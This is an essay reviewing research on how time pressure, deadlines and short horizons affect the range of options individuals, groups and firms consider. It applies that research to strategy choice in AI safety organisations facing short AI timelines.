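Urgency can also distort how people choose between options they already have. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) gave people a choice between two tasks, one of which paid less but had a shorter deadline. Government Executive (2018) describes a version in which the task took three minutes and people had either ten minutes or 24 hours to do it, so both deadlines left plenty of time. Some people still chose the worse-paid task, in one case taking a $20 gift card over a $25 one.

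When the reward was chocolates, 31% chose the urgent task with the smaller reward, according to the *Press Herald*. The marketing newsletter *Why We Buy* reports 13.3% for the control group. If that is right, urgency changed the choice of fewer than one person in five, and most people in both groups picked the better reward.

The researchers ran five experiments in all. Ercolano (2018), in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*, a Johns Hopkins University press release, adds that the effect was stronger in people who considered themselves generally busy. It was weaker when the researchers reminded people of the payoffs just as they were choosing. An organisation could easily do the same by listing each project's due date alongside what the project would achieve.

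People may not behave like this when they have many tasks to manage. In *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, a master's thesis, Wu (2024) had people play a game in which each task had a deadline and a point value. Those who planned the order of their tasks did nearly as well as possible. Those who didn't plan made the opposite mistake, giving too much weight to the points and too little to the deadlines. The thesis is not a replication of the earlier work, because missing a deadline in the game had real consequences. But its results suggest that people have no general tendency to put urgent things first.

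The effect also depends on a contrast between an urgent task and one that can wait. Expecting transformative AI soon makes almost every project more urgent, so it may not favour any of them in this way. The effect is more likely to favour projects with their own deadlines. A government consultation that closes on Friday could take a week from more important work, whether an organisation has short or long timelines. That would be a poor choice among known options, but it wouldn't reduce the number of options people had thought of.

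### Expecting to run out of time

Many people with short timelines think there may be too little time to make AI safe, not just that time is limited. DeDonno and Demaree (2008), in *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, tested a belief of this kind on 163 undergraduates.

The students drew 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card won play money, but some also brought a loss. Two decks had large wins and even larger losses, so to do well, students had to discover that the other two decks were better. The researchers told all the students to choose each card within two seconds. They told one group that this was typically enough time to learn the task and complete it successfully, and the other group that it typically was not.

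Students who thought the time was sufficient drew about 61 of their 100 cards from the good decks, while the others drew about 55, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.004). The difference did not shrink significantly during the game, although the students had heard the message only once, before they started.

DeDonno and Demaree take this as a sign that such a message can have a long-lasting effect. But participants spent little more than three minutes choosing (100 cards at two seconds each). Someone who holds a belief about AI for a year might get used to it or be worn down by it, and an experiment this short can't show which is more likely.

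The experiment is also less clean than it first appears because, according to a footnote, the researchers varied the real time for each choice as well. They left out those results because they doubted that the change had worked and because it had no significant effect on performance.

Telling students that the time is usually too short to succeed also tells them that they will probably fail. They may have done worse because they felt rushed, or because they saw little point in trying. This ambiguity is a design flaw for most purposes, but it may make the experiment more relevant to AI safety, where short timelines and pessimism also often come together. If pessimism caused the worse performance, people who expect AI soon but think the problem is manageable should be affected less.

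All four decks were on the screen from the start, so the students didn't have to come up with options, only learn which ones were good. The experiment supports the idea that a belief about time can harm that kind of learning.

### Seeing a smaller task when the deadline is near

A near deadline could also lead to a short list without anyone feeling rushed. Zhu and two colleagues found what they call the mere deadline effect, which Ercolano also describes. In three experiments, people with a distant deadline for a task, such as planning for retirement or organising a party, thought the task was harder and committed more time and money to it than people with a closer deadline. The deadlines were set by circumstances unrelated to the task's difficulty. People seem to reason that hard tasks usually have long deadlines, so a task with a long deadline must be hard.

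If this applies to AI safety, an organisation that expects transformative AI in three years would see choosing a strategy as a smaller task than if it expected AI in fifteen. It might set aside an afternoon for the choice instead of a month, and so consider fewer options. Its staff could feel calm throughout, so a survey of how rushed they felt would not detect the problem.

In two further experiments, the effect was weaker when the task had a clear procedure or when people had done it before. Choosing a strategy for AI safety has no clear procedure, and few people have done it many times, so the effect ought to be strongest there. But the experiments were about parties and pensions, where people can easily treat the deadline as a clue to the size of the job. Somebody who has thought for years about how hard AI safety is has much better clues than the deadline.

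Zhu and her colleagues argue that a long deadline can also be a disadvantage, because people are more likely to put off or give up on a task that looks harder. An organisation with long timelines might plan a thorough review of its strategy and never carry it out.

A classic finding about deadlines has failed to replicate, which is another reason to be cautious about all of these results. In 2002, Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that evenly spaced deadlines set by somebody else reduced procrastination and improved people's work. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the study and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. The study involved real deadlines and did not concern the number of ideas people have, so the failed replication does not undermine the experiments with detectives.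 It does suggest giving less weight to striking deadline effects that only one team has found, which so far include the mere urgency and mere deadline effects.

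## Experiments with real time limits and shorter horizons

Some other experiments set a real limit on how long people can think about each choice. Others let people think as long as they like but vary how many choices they have left, and so how many chances they have to use what they learn. The second kind is closer to what a belief in short timelines implies.

### 400 milliseconds per choice

In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022), 99 people played a game with four keys. Each key gave a varying number of points, and players could only find out which was best by trying them. They played 40 rounds of 20 choices. They had unlimited time for each choice in half the rounds and 400 milliseconds in the other half, where slower choices earned no points.

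In games like this, a player must keep deciding whether to exploit a key that has given high rewards or explore others that might give higher ones. Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring. In *directed exploration*, a person tries an option because she knows little about it. In *random exploration*, her choices become more variable, so she sometimes strays from the option that looks best and learns something by accident.

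Under the time limit, players repeated their previous choice more often (odds ratio 1.40). Someone who repeated half her choices without a limit would repeat about 58% of them with one. Players also earned fewer points and spread their choices less evenly over the four keys. Entropy, which measures this spread, fell by 0.12, but the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.23, so the true drop could be tiny.

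Directed exploration also fell. With unlimited time, players briefly favoured keys they knew little about, around the third choice of a round. Under the time limit, they almost stopped doing this. When all four keys paid the same on average, players were also less likely to pick the one with the most variable payouts if their time was limited.

Random exploration rose by the researchers' measure, because choices followed the keys' estimated values less closely. This is compatible with the drop in variety, because players often strayed from the best option by repeating keys that had given low rewards.

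Wu and colleagues think the players were sensibly saving effort. Players took longer to choose when they were more uncertain about the keys, which suggests that weighing uncertainty takes time. With only 400 milliseconds to choose, relying on familiar keys takes less effort. A mathematical model in *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) produces a similar pattern without including stress or panic. When the penalty for thinking rises, the model's agent does less directed exploration and repeats its choices more, however many choices remain. So a sensible agent could behave as the players did, although this does not prove that they had the same reason.

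One result fits this explanation less well. Under the time limit, players who kept favouring uncertain keys earned more, so some of the others may have reduced their exploration too much. But the players who kept exploring may just have found exploring easier. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, found that measures of exploration in such games are closely related to working memory.

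Even if the players were right to save effort, their reason hardly applies to AI safety strategy. Every round had 20 choices, so information was just as useful under the time limit, which changed only how much effort thinking took. Short AI timelines, by contrast, mainly reduce the time left to use what one learns.

### Experiments where pressure increased exploration

Wu and colleagues also review experiments that found the opposite. In some, people and monkeys favored uncertain options more when they had to hurry. In others, people whose attention was overloaded chose less consistently and picked the best option less often. But earlier work also supports Wu and colleagues' result, including an experiment in which people under pressure fell back on old routines even when this led to serious mistakes.

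These experiments suggest that people cope with time pressure in two ways: some speed up, which makes their choices noisier, and others repeat what they did before. Noisier choices can look like exploration, so people who speed up might score as more exploratory than people with plenty of time. That score would be poor evidence that they had considered more options.

The results may also depend on whether people stand to gain or lose. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, time pressure made people prefer a known payoff to an uncertain one when they could win money, and the reverse when they could lose it. The players in Wu and colleagues' own study could only win. People in AI safety often think of their work as preventing a catastrophe, so a close deadline might push them towards gambles instead of familiar projects. They could still overlook options, because someone can commit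 fully to a long shot without having considered the alternatives.

### The first idea that comes to mind

The players in these games could see every option from the start. Sports researchers have studied what happens when people must think up the options themselves. In *The effect of time constraint on anticipation, decision making, and option generation*, Belling, Suss and Ward (2015) showed 21 recreational soccer players clips of a match. Each clip stopped just before the player with the ball acted, and the screen then showed only the ball and the lines of the pitch. In some trials, participants imagined having the ball and drew the moves they were considering. In others, they imagined defending and drew what the opponent might do. They had ten seconds in half the trials and no time limit in the rest. Two experienced players had already listed the relevant options for each clip.

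When participants chose their own move, they listed fewer options with the time limit. The number of irrelevant options fell by 0.70 standard deviations, while the number of relevant ones rose slightly. On average, participants picked the best move in 1.33 of six clips with the limit and 0.90 of six without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also listed fewer options when predicting an opponent's move, but there the number of irrelevant options did not fall significantly more than the number of relevant ones.

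The review *Perceptual-cognitive skills and talent development environments in soccer* describes a larger study with a similar result, in which Musculus and colleagues tested 80 male players. The players thought of better options and made better decisions under a time limit, but did worse at both when shown an opponent close by. A close opponent also makes the situation harder to play, so threat may not explain the decline.

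Johnson and Raab argue that short lists can be good enough because people in a familiar situation tend to think of a good option first and can often just choose it. They call this rule of thumb *Take The First*. In their experiment, which Belling and colleagues summarise, 85 handball players watched clips of play, said the first move that came to mind, added any others, and then chose one. The players named only two or three moves, and the first was usually better than the later ones.

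Players who named more moves also made worse final choices, but the extra moves may not have caused the bad choices. Weaker players might both name more moves and choose badly. A follow-up with 69 players of different abilities fits this explanation, since the better players named fewer moves and chose better ones.

The rule works because memory does not supply options in random order. *Cognition in elite soccer players* describes how a situation triggers responses based on past experience of similar situations. The formula for how many options to examine before a deadline assumed that each new option was as likely to be good as the last. If the best options come first, examining more options helps less than the formula implies.

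This is the basis of a serious reply to the narrowing hypothesis: people who are short of time may consider fewer options but choose as well as they would with more time.

Even in sport and chess, more thought often helps. In *Elite Players Invest Additional Time for Making Better Embodied Choices*, elite handball players picked the best option 45% of the time and amateurs 21%. When they picked it, the elite players took about a fifth of a second longer than the amateurs. Belling and colleagues cite research in which both chess experts and weaker tournament players found better moves by deliberating than the ones they first thought of. They also cite a finding that grandmasters made far more blunders with about one minute per move than with about three.

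Their own results also suggest that a longer list of options can help if the options are relevant. When players chose a move under the time limit, those who listed more relevant options picked the best move more often (r = 0.63). Without the limit there was no such relationship. With 21 players, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Part of the correlation probably arises because the best move was presumably one of the relevant options, so players who listed more of those were more likely to include it.

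### Why the rule should fail for new problems

Taking the first option that comes to mind should work when a person has faced many similar situations and learned which responses succeeded. Without that feedback, an idea may come to mind quickly only because it is familiar. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) asked chess players for a quick choice, then for other candidate moves, and then for their best choice. Less skilled players were more vulnerable in tactical positions, which depend on short-term threats and opportunities.

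A machine learning researcher choosing a strategy for AI safety will probably think first of a research project, while a former civil servant may think of a briefing for ministers. Either could be a good idea, but the order in which people think of such ideas mostly reflects their careers. The Korean detectives produced worse hypotheses as well as fewer, which is another reason to doubt that people always lose their weakest ideas first.

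AI safety organisations also do a lot of well-practised work. An engineer who has fixed hundreds of failed training runs can usually trust her first guess about what went wrong. A grant-maker who has read hundreds of applications from students may have similarly good instincts about the next one, provided she has learned how the earlier grants turned out. People get little such practice at choosing a strategy, so an organisation should worry more about short lists of options there than in its routine work.

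### Exploring more when more choices remain

Other experiments put no limit on thinking time and vary the *horizon*, the number of opportunities that remain. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a visitor to a new city. If she is staying for several months, she could try an unfamiliar dish and find a favourite to order many times, but if she leaves tomorrow, she has little opportunity to benefit from what she learns.

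*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the *horizon task* to measure this. A participant plays a series of games with two slot machines, one of which pays more on average. The researchers dictate her first four choices in each game, which lets them control what she knows about each machine. In some games she tries each machine twice, and in others she tries one once and the other three times. She then makes either one or six free choices.

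The researchers compare the first free choice in short and long games. At that point, the player knows just as much in both, and only the number of choices left differs. If she has tried one machine only once and picks it more often in long games than in short ones, she is doing directed exploration. If she has tried both equally and picks the lower-paying one more often in long games, she is doing random exploration.

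Wilson and colleagues found that people did more of both when they had six choices left. The effects can be modest. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 82 students, who chose the lower-paying machine 29% of the time in short games and 36% in long ones. Their choices of the lesser-known machine rose only from 51% to 55%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.084).

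Much larger samples leave little doubt that both effects exist. Luo and colleagues found both in pooled data from 1,392 people, who made more than a million choices in total. They also found that choices in long games became more predictable as the end approached. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* reports a similar result from a different game, in which people chose an entirely new option more often when they had a longer horizon.

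This is the best evidence so far that people explore less when they see fewer opportunities ahead, even if nobody hurries them. But it doesn't show that they explore too little. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that theories of ideal choice predict more interest in unfamiliar options when the horizon is longer. The extra randomness in people's choices at longer horizons is harder to justify, because an ideal player would never choose at random. So when the horizon shortens, people lose some useful curiosity but also make fewer random choices.

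The task could not easily detect overreaction anyway. With one choice left, people have no later choice in which to use what they learn, so the ideal amount of exploration is zero and nobody can explore too little. A better test would give people two or three choices, so that some exploration is worthwhile, and check whether they stop exploring too soon. That would be closer to the position of an organisation with three years left.

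The horizon also depends on how often a decision comes up. An organisation that chooses a new research experiment every month makes 36 choices in three years, six times as many as in the long version of the game. It may only choose once whether to found a university department. So people with short timelines have good reason to stop exploring options for rare, slow decisions, but much less reason to stop for frequent ones.

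Finally, participants in the horizon task see both machines on the screen and only decide which to try. A longer horizon makes people more willing to test an unfamiliar option they already know exists. It may also make them think of more options, but the task doesn't measure that.

### Does a distant deadline widen thinking?

Research on shopping suggests that long timelines don't widen thinking, though they presumably should if short ones narrow it. *Choosing Here and Now versus There and Later* (Goodman and Malkoc, 2012) reports six studies of how large an assortment people want to choose from. People generally preferred larger assortments when choosing for the here and now, but were more likely to prefer small ones when choosing for a distant time or place.

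Goodman and Malkoc's explanation is that the options in a category look more alike when they are distant, so a few seem as good as many. *Mental Representation and Perceived Similarity* (2013) proposes a similar mechanism, in which people who think about products abstractly focus on the general goal and see the alternatives as interchangeable ways of reaching it.

Someone who expects transformative AI in 2050 might likewise list "influence governments" as a single option. Someone who expects it in 2029 has to ask which government, which official and which bill, and might find several quite different options. Her list could then be longer than the first person's, although she might also have dropped whole categories that the first person kept. Anyone counting options would need to decide in advance how finely to divide them, because otherwise either person could appear to have more.

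The analogy is loose, however, because shoppers were saying how many options they wanted somebody else to provide, not how many they could think of. They might also have wanted a small assortment for the future because they did not expect to care much about the choice, whereas people with long AI timelines may care a great deal.

The effect also reversed when people weighed how desirable the options were against how feasible they were. AI safety organisations regularly do this when they plan, so the reversed effect may be more relevant. If so, long timelines would make people want more options.

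A longer horizon in the horizon task gives participants more chances to use what they learn, whereas the shopping studies vary how distant the time is that a choice concerns, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. Long AI timelines involve both changes. They give an organisation more opportunities to benefit from exploring, but they also make the event it is preparing for more remote, and these changes could have opposite effects.

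If people with short and long timelines listed equally many options, short timelines might have no effect, or each group might be overlooking options for a different reason. Checking each list against options that outsiders had judged worthwhile would help distinguish these explanations.

### From milliseconds to years

Three years is more than 200 million times as long as 400 milliseconds. The results are relevant to AI timelines only if the effects seen in a short experiment can also occur over years.

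Some results from experiments with time limits cannot be applied to planning over years. The players in Wu and colleagues' experiment had too little time to weigh their uncertainty about four keys, but anyone planning for the next three years has the few seconds this takes. However, the idea that information is worth less when fewer decisions can use it applies over any period.

Sadeghiyeh and colleagues tested whether choices over seconds are related to preferences over months. They asked participants whether they would prefer, for example, $11 today or $30 in a week, with delays of up to about six months. People who more often took the smaller, earlier sum also did less directed exploration in the slot-machine game. But this relationship appeared to come from how people treated the lesser-known machine when they had only one choice left, not from how much they sought information when they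 had six. With one choice left there is no later choice to plan for, so the result is weak evidence that both tasks measure how people think about the future.

Results do not always carry over even between tasks of similar length. Witte and colleagues gave people three games that measure exploration, and 175 of the participants returned for a second session six weeks later. In one game, the horizon task, a longer horizon increased directed exploration in both sessions. But a person's directed exploration in that task correlated only weakly with their directed exploration in the other two games (r = 0.12 and 0.17). The researchers also tried to extract a more general measure from all three games, but it did not significantly predict how exploratory people said they were.

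This makes it unwise to use such games to identify which strategists will overlook options. It does less damage to the claim that people explore more on average when the horizon is longer. The horizon task measured individuals unreliably, with a correlation of only about 0.3 between the two sessions, which would weaken any correlation with other games. But a change in horizon can affect a group as a whole even if the task ranks its members poorly.

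Short time limits would most plausibly matter over years through their effect on an organisation's many individual decisions. If short timelines lead an organisation to take on more work, its staff will have less time for each decision. They may give a strategic question the last ten minutes of a meeting instead of a whole afternoon. The experiments suggest that some people in that position would repeat what they did before or choose the first idea that came to mind. These small but real time limits would recur every week, so the effect could last three years without anyone feeling rushed the whole time.

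An organisation could check this fairly easily by recording how many hours it spends on each strategic decision and how many distinct options it considers, then seeing whether both fall when its timelines shorten. If it still spends as long on each decision, the experiments with real time limits would have little relevance to it.

Returning to the question can help a group find ideas it missed in a rushed session. Suppose a group has a 70% chance of missing a particular idea in a rushed session and a 50% chance in an unhurried one. After six independent sessions, the chance that it has still missed the idea falls to 12% if the sessions were rushed and 2% if they were unhurried. But sessions with the same people are rarely independent. If a group starts each meeting from the list it made at the last one, six sessions may be little more likely than one to produce the missing idea.

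## Studies of groups and organisations under time pressure

Most of the experiments so far tested people working alone in one or two sessions, whereas AI safety organisations choose strategies in groups over weeks or months. A group can make up for what one member misses, but only if another member thinks of it and the others listen.

Few studies of groups count the options considered. Researchers can rarely assign time pressure at random in a real organisation, so these studies are weaker evidence of cause and effect than short experiments with individuals. But they cover things those experiments leave out, such as who gets heard in a meeting and whether a group later adds options it missed at first.

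### Threat rigidity

In 1981 the organisational researchers Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threats in much the same way. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, an online summary of their paper, people under threat take in less information from fewer sources, and control passes to fewer people higher up the hierarchy. Both changes push an organisation towards the response it has practised most, a tendency researchers call *threat rigidity*.

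A research organisation that behaved this way after an alarming forecast would do more of the research it already does, and its director would decide which projects to expand. Options could disappear even if every employee still had plenty of ideas, because those ideas would not reach the director. Experiments on individuals cannot detect this kind of narrowing.

However, the thesis is about danger rather than time. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied it to a company that was cutting jobs, define a threat as something that makes people expect harm to their vital interests. By this definition, someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 and thinks it will go well perceives no threat, while someone who expects a catastrophe in 2045 may well perceive one. If AI safety organisations are rigid, their estimates of the danger might therefore explain it better than their timelines do. Comparing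 organisations that agree about the danger but disagree about the date would help to separate the two explanations.

Staw and his colleagues also thought the effect could reverse. According to Psych Safety, they expected a group to close ranks, support its leaders and ignore unusual proposals when it blames the threat on outsiders and believes it can win. They expected more dissent and looser control when the group blames itself or expects to lose. On this view, an organisation that still hopes to prevent a catastrophe would be more rigid than one that has given up. In DeDonno and Demaree's card-game study, however, students did worse when told that the time was usually too short to succeed. Both could be right, since pessimism might make each person learn less while making the group argue more.

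Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that "rigidity" has become a pejorative term, although Staw and his colleagues argued that the response could be useful. Repeating what worked before is often sensible when conditions change gradually, but dangerous when they change so much that past experience no longer applies. The arrival of transformative AI would be a drastic change, so falling back on habit would do more harm in choosing a strategy than in routine work.

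There is less evidence for threat rigidity than its fame suggests. Staw and his colleagues reviewed existing research instead of collecting new data, and most of their evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. More than forty years later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had cited the theory widely but developed it little, and had often ignored its assumptions. It still lists as open questions which threats make people rigid and under what conditions.

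Some evidence goes against the threat-rigidity thesis. In experiments on small groups, summarised by the Simons Center (2012), Driskell and Salas found that under stress both leaders and members became more receptive to information from others. If leaders listen more under stress, less information may be lost at the top than the thesis implies. Threat rigidity is best treated as a plausible account of how an organisation could narrow its options, and it still needs testing in each setting.

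### Experiments on groups in a hurry

Karau and Kelly developed the Attentional Focus Model, which deals directly with time pressure, and review it in *Time Pressure and Team Performance* (Karau and Kelly, 2004). In this model, as pressure rises, a group concentrates on whatever seems most relevant to its task and ignores the rest. This helps at first because members waste less time, but eventually they start to miss things that matter or skip conversations they need to coordinate.

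*Time Pressure, Performance, and Awareness of Group Members in Co-acting Groups* (Baumann, 1998) describes the 1992 experiment in which Karau and Kelly first tested this model. Groups performed best under intermediate pressure and socialised less as the pressure rose. But Karau and Kelly created the pressure by giving some groups less time, which also made the task harder.

Baumann tried to separate pressure from difficulty. He had people solve anagrams in groups of three, sitting side by side but working separately. All the groups had the same amount of time, but some were given three quarters of the number of anagrams an average person could finish, some that number, and some one and a half times that number. The middle condition again produced the best results, even after he adjusted for how hard people found the task and how much effort they made.

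His measure makes the result hard to interpret. He scored the share of anagrams that each person solved, so people given more anagrams had to solve more to get the same score. He adjusted for scores in a practice round, but those under the most pressure may still have solved the most anagrams in total. The members also did not work together, so the pattern could be an effect on individuals rather than on groups.

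Baumann also found that pressure made people notice less about their companions' appearance. Scores for this were about a third lower in the most pressured groups than in the least pressured, but people's estimates of how well their companions were doing stayed about as accurate. Baumann had asked about performance after the practice round, so people knew that it mattered. Under pressure, they seem to have ignored mainly what they considered irrelevant. This is efficient when people know what is relevant, but someone looking for a new strategy often doesn't. The first hint of one might come from a colleague whose work seems unrelated to the problem.

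A group also has to combine what its members know. *Group interaction and group decision-making* describes an experiment in which each group chose between drugs. The members' combined information always favoured the same drug, but each member's initial information favoured a wrong one, so the group had to pool its information to find the right answer. Time pressure led to worse decisions only when the members' initial information pointed strongly to the wrong drug.

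This condition may often hold in AI safety, because people who read the same forecasts and commentary can arrive at a meeting already agreeing. A hurried meeting would then mostly confirm what they thought. A short meeting is less risky for an organisation whose members start out disagreeing. In the same experiment, some groups received labels showing which information only some members had. These groups shared more of that information and made better decisions.

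Not every study finds that time pressure makes it harder for groups to pool information. Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, notes that Kelly and Karau (1999) unexpectedly found that groups under time pressure tended to solve a problem of this kind. Kelly and Karau's model allows for this, because moderate pressure could keep a group's attention on the facts that matter. But the model predicts that performance improves up to some level of pressure and worsens beyond it, so it fits most results unless researchers can specify that level in advance.

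Suddenly changing a deadline may do harm that a fixed deadline does not. *Task context changes* reports two experiments on teams doing creative work, one in which the time available changed unexpectedly and one in which the workload did. Teams that changed their pace in response were less creative, and the effect depended on when the change came.

METR's assessment in November was an unexpected change of this sort for many people in AI safety. If the disruption matters more than the deadline, an organisation that has for years expected transformative AI by 2030 should suffer less than one that adopted the same view last month. The second should also recover as it gets used to the new pace. If being short of time is what matters, both should have the same difficulty for as long as they hold the belief.

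### How managers and engineers cope

People in organisations can respond to pressure in ways that experiments usually rule out. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, asked 220 experienced professionals, most of them managers or directors, to describe a recent decision made under time pressure. The participants then rated how much they had used each of 37 ways of coping, and 209 gave usable answers.

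Maule and Summers sorted these into six strategies and calculated how much people used each, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal):

| Strategy | Average use |
|---|---|
| Working longer | 3.20 |
| Concentrating on the most important information | 3.07 |
| Relying on intuition | 2.96 |
| Thinking faster | 2.70 |
| Involving other people | 2.70 |
| Ignoring or renegotiating the deadline | 1.81 |

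Working longer and involving others had not appeared in laboratory studies, because participants can't stay late or call a colleague. Both could help keep the range of options from narrowing. An organisation that expects to have less time could hire people or ask outsiders for ideas, and end up with more options than before. Relying on intuition is more worrying, because managers who did so also tended to report that the quality of their decision had suffered.

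Renegotiating the deadline was the strategy managers used least, and Maule and Summers could not tell whether managers disliked it or found it impractical. For an AI safety organisation, it would mean trying to slow AI development. If these organisations also tend to treat deadlines as fixed, they could overlook ways to do this. Lifland and colleagues did consider slowing development, since they called for an industry-wide pause after shortening their forecasts.

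The survey has serious limits because it relied on memory, asked only about decisions made under pressure and did not count the options anyone considered. Managers who reported using one strategy more also tended to report using the others more. Maule and Summers take this to mean that people combine strategies, but some participants may have given high ratings to everything. In a later poster, *The Effects of Time Pressure on Managerial Decision Making* (Summers and Maule, 2020), they suggest that people's reactions to time demands also depend on whether they have faced a similar decision before. Managers' experience with tenders and staffing may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a strategy for AI safety.

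Researchers have studied work under deadlines more extensively in software engineering. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. A safety organisation could likewise choose worse topics while publishing more papers and briefings, and the extra output would make it look unusually effective to outsiders and perhaps to its own staff.

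The comparison is limited because software teams usually know what they have to build. Time pressure affects how well they carry out a plan, whereas the narrowing hypothesis is about which plans people think of. Kuutila and colleagues do describe one mechanism that applies to both. People who lack time may focus more on immediate goals and less on distant ones, as when an engineer chooses a quick fix that will cause trouble later. This can also stop her polishing a feature that is already good enough. In AI safety, it would mean fewer unnecessary revisions and less thought about next year.

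Kuutila and colleagues also distinguish pressure that people experience as a challenge from pressure that hinders them. A team may feel energised when finishing on time is important, but hindered when its schedule is impossible to meet. They mention the ground crew of Apollo 13 as an example of people working exceptionally well with almost no time. That crew had a well-defined problem and years of training, so it is a better model for responding to a specific AI emergency than for deciding which emergencies to prepare for.

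### Whether gaps in the first list close

British detectives who lead serious crime investigations must record each decision and their reasons for it in a numbered logbook. These logs are a rare record of how people's ideas develop over a long investigation. Dando and Ormerod (2017), in *Analysing decision logs to understand decision-making in serious crime investigations*, examined 60 of them from two police forces. They counted the distinct hypotheses in each quarter of a log and compared seven officers who had led investigations for at least five years with seven who had done so for three years or less.

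Experienced officers recorded an average of 2.8 hypotheses in the first quarter, and less experienced officers recorded 1.4. Both groups recorded fewer in later quarters. Over all four quarters, the experienced officers averaged about 5.4 hypotheses and the less experienced about 3.3, so the gap widened even though the investigations often lasted for months.

Dando and Ormerod did not measure time pressure, so the logs do not show that it caused short lists. The logs are relevant to another part of the narrowing hypothesis, the claim that an early loss of options can last. The loss did last, at least in what the officers wrote down. In the early stages, the less experienced officers opened more new sources of evidence than the experienced officers, but Dando and Ormerod think the less experienced officers were often gathering support for a single theory.

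In one case a man was found dead in a park with head injuries, and the officer in charge treated the death as murder by a stranger. When a pathologist reported that the injuries fitted a fall, the officer wrote that this evidence was unreliable and should be ignored. A second officer then took over and, about 20 hours after the police learned of the death, listed several explanations, including an accident. The investigation eventually concluded that the man had died accidentally and had not been robbed.

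The new officer had led investigations for less than two years, so experience doesn't explain the change. He had no stake in the first theory, and the handover gave him a reason to review the evidence. Dando and Ormerod found that investigations often changed direction when a new officer took over. One meeting led by someone new may therefore do more to restore missing options than several more meetings of the same people.

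In the longest case, investigators spent nearly two years on the theory that a missing woman's husband had killed her. They were right, but for almost a year they made no progress. They made progress again after an officer reviewed the existing evidence and recorded a contradiction. The husband had phoned two people to ask where his wife was, and then told them that she had gone to see a friend. A group's long commitment to one idea therefore does not by itself prove that the idea is wrong.

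The logs may not reflect what officers thought, since a new officer might consider an alternative but leave it out for fear of looking unsure. With only 14 officers, a few careful record-keepers could also produce much of the difference. Experience mattered in this study, but in the experiment by Alison and colleagues it did not keep officers who felt rushed from generating fewer hypotheses.

People also miss many possibilities when nobody rushes them. Dando and Ormerod cite a study in which police officers came up with only half the hypotheses that a panel of senior investigators thought each case required. In another, car mechanics thought of fewer than a fifth of the possible faults but believed their lists were complete. If AI safety organisations consider few strategies, they might have been missing many of the others before their timelines shortened.

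### Firms that decided faster and considered more

The main evidence against the narrowing hypothesis comes from *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a study of eight microcomputer makers in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition were changing so fast that information quickly went out of date. Eisenhardt and her colleagues interviewed every member of each firm's top management and reconstructed one or two major decisions per firm.

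| Firm | Decision | Months taken | Alternatives considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | Whether to form an alliance | 3 | 4 |
| Forefront | Whether to develop a new product | 2 | 3 |
| Promise | Whether to change strategy | 4 | 3 |
| Triumph | Whether to change strategy | 1.5 | 4 |
| Triumph | Which product to make next | 1.5 | 2 |
| Omicron | Whether to change strategy | 12 | 2 |
| Omicron | Which new strategy to adopt | 6 | 2 |
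| Neutron | Whether to form an alliance | 12 | 2 |
| Alpha | Whether to develop a new product | 12 | 2 |
| Presidential | Whether to develop a new product | 18 | 2 |

The four faster firms considered 3.2 alternatives per decision on average, and the slower firms always considered two. The faster firms also compared their alternatives side by side, while three of the four slower ones usually looked for a second only after the first had failed.

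Eisenhardt argues that comparing several alternatives at once saves time. A strategy, like a car, is hard to judge without looking at others. Managers who have several options are also less attached to any one of them, so they give up a bad one sooner. If their first choice falls through, they already have another.

Zap's managers, for example, foresaw a cash shortage and considered an alliance, a public offering, bank loans and more venture capital, while negotiating with several possible partners. When their preferred partner withdrew, they quickly reached a deal with their second choice. They also had a line of credit and were ready to go public if that deal failed. Presidential's managers, by contrast, explored one product for nine months. When it fell through, they needed another five months to find an alternative.

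The faster firms kept this manageable by analysing each alternative quickly, much as is best in the model by Moreno-Bote and colleagues when a searcher can run only a few tests.

Firms like Zap are evidence against the view that haste must reduce the number of options considered, but eight firms cannot show how common such firms are. If speed and the number of alternatives were unrelated, there would be about a 1 in 70 chance that the four firms with the most alternatives were also the four fastest. That figure overstates the evidence, because Eisenhardt developed her ideas from the same firms, by searching for whatever separated the fast from the slow. She also looked at power and conflict, and found no link with speed. With that many comparisons, the link with alternatives could be due to chance.

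Even if the pattern is real, comparing alternatives may not have caused the speed, because better managers might both compare alternatives and decide quickly. The faster firms' managers also closely followed current figures, such as orders and cash, and relied on experienced advisers. An AI safety organisation can't use weekly sales figures to check whether its strategy is working, so it might find quick comparisons harder.

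The difference in the number of alternatives was also small, about one per decision, and it depends on what counts as an alternative. Zap's alliance, for example, counts as one alternative, although its managers were negotiating with several partners.

The faster firms generally did better afterwards, while Neutron went bankrupt within about a year. Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance tenuous, because so much else affects a firm's results. In *Deciding Fast*, Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2021) found that the supposed benefit of quick decisions in fast-changing industries varies markedly with how plentiful resources are.

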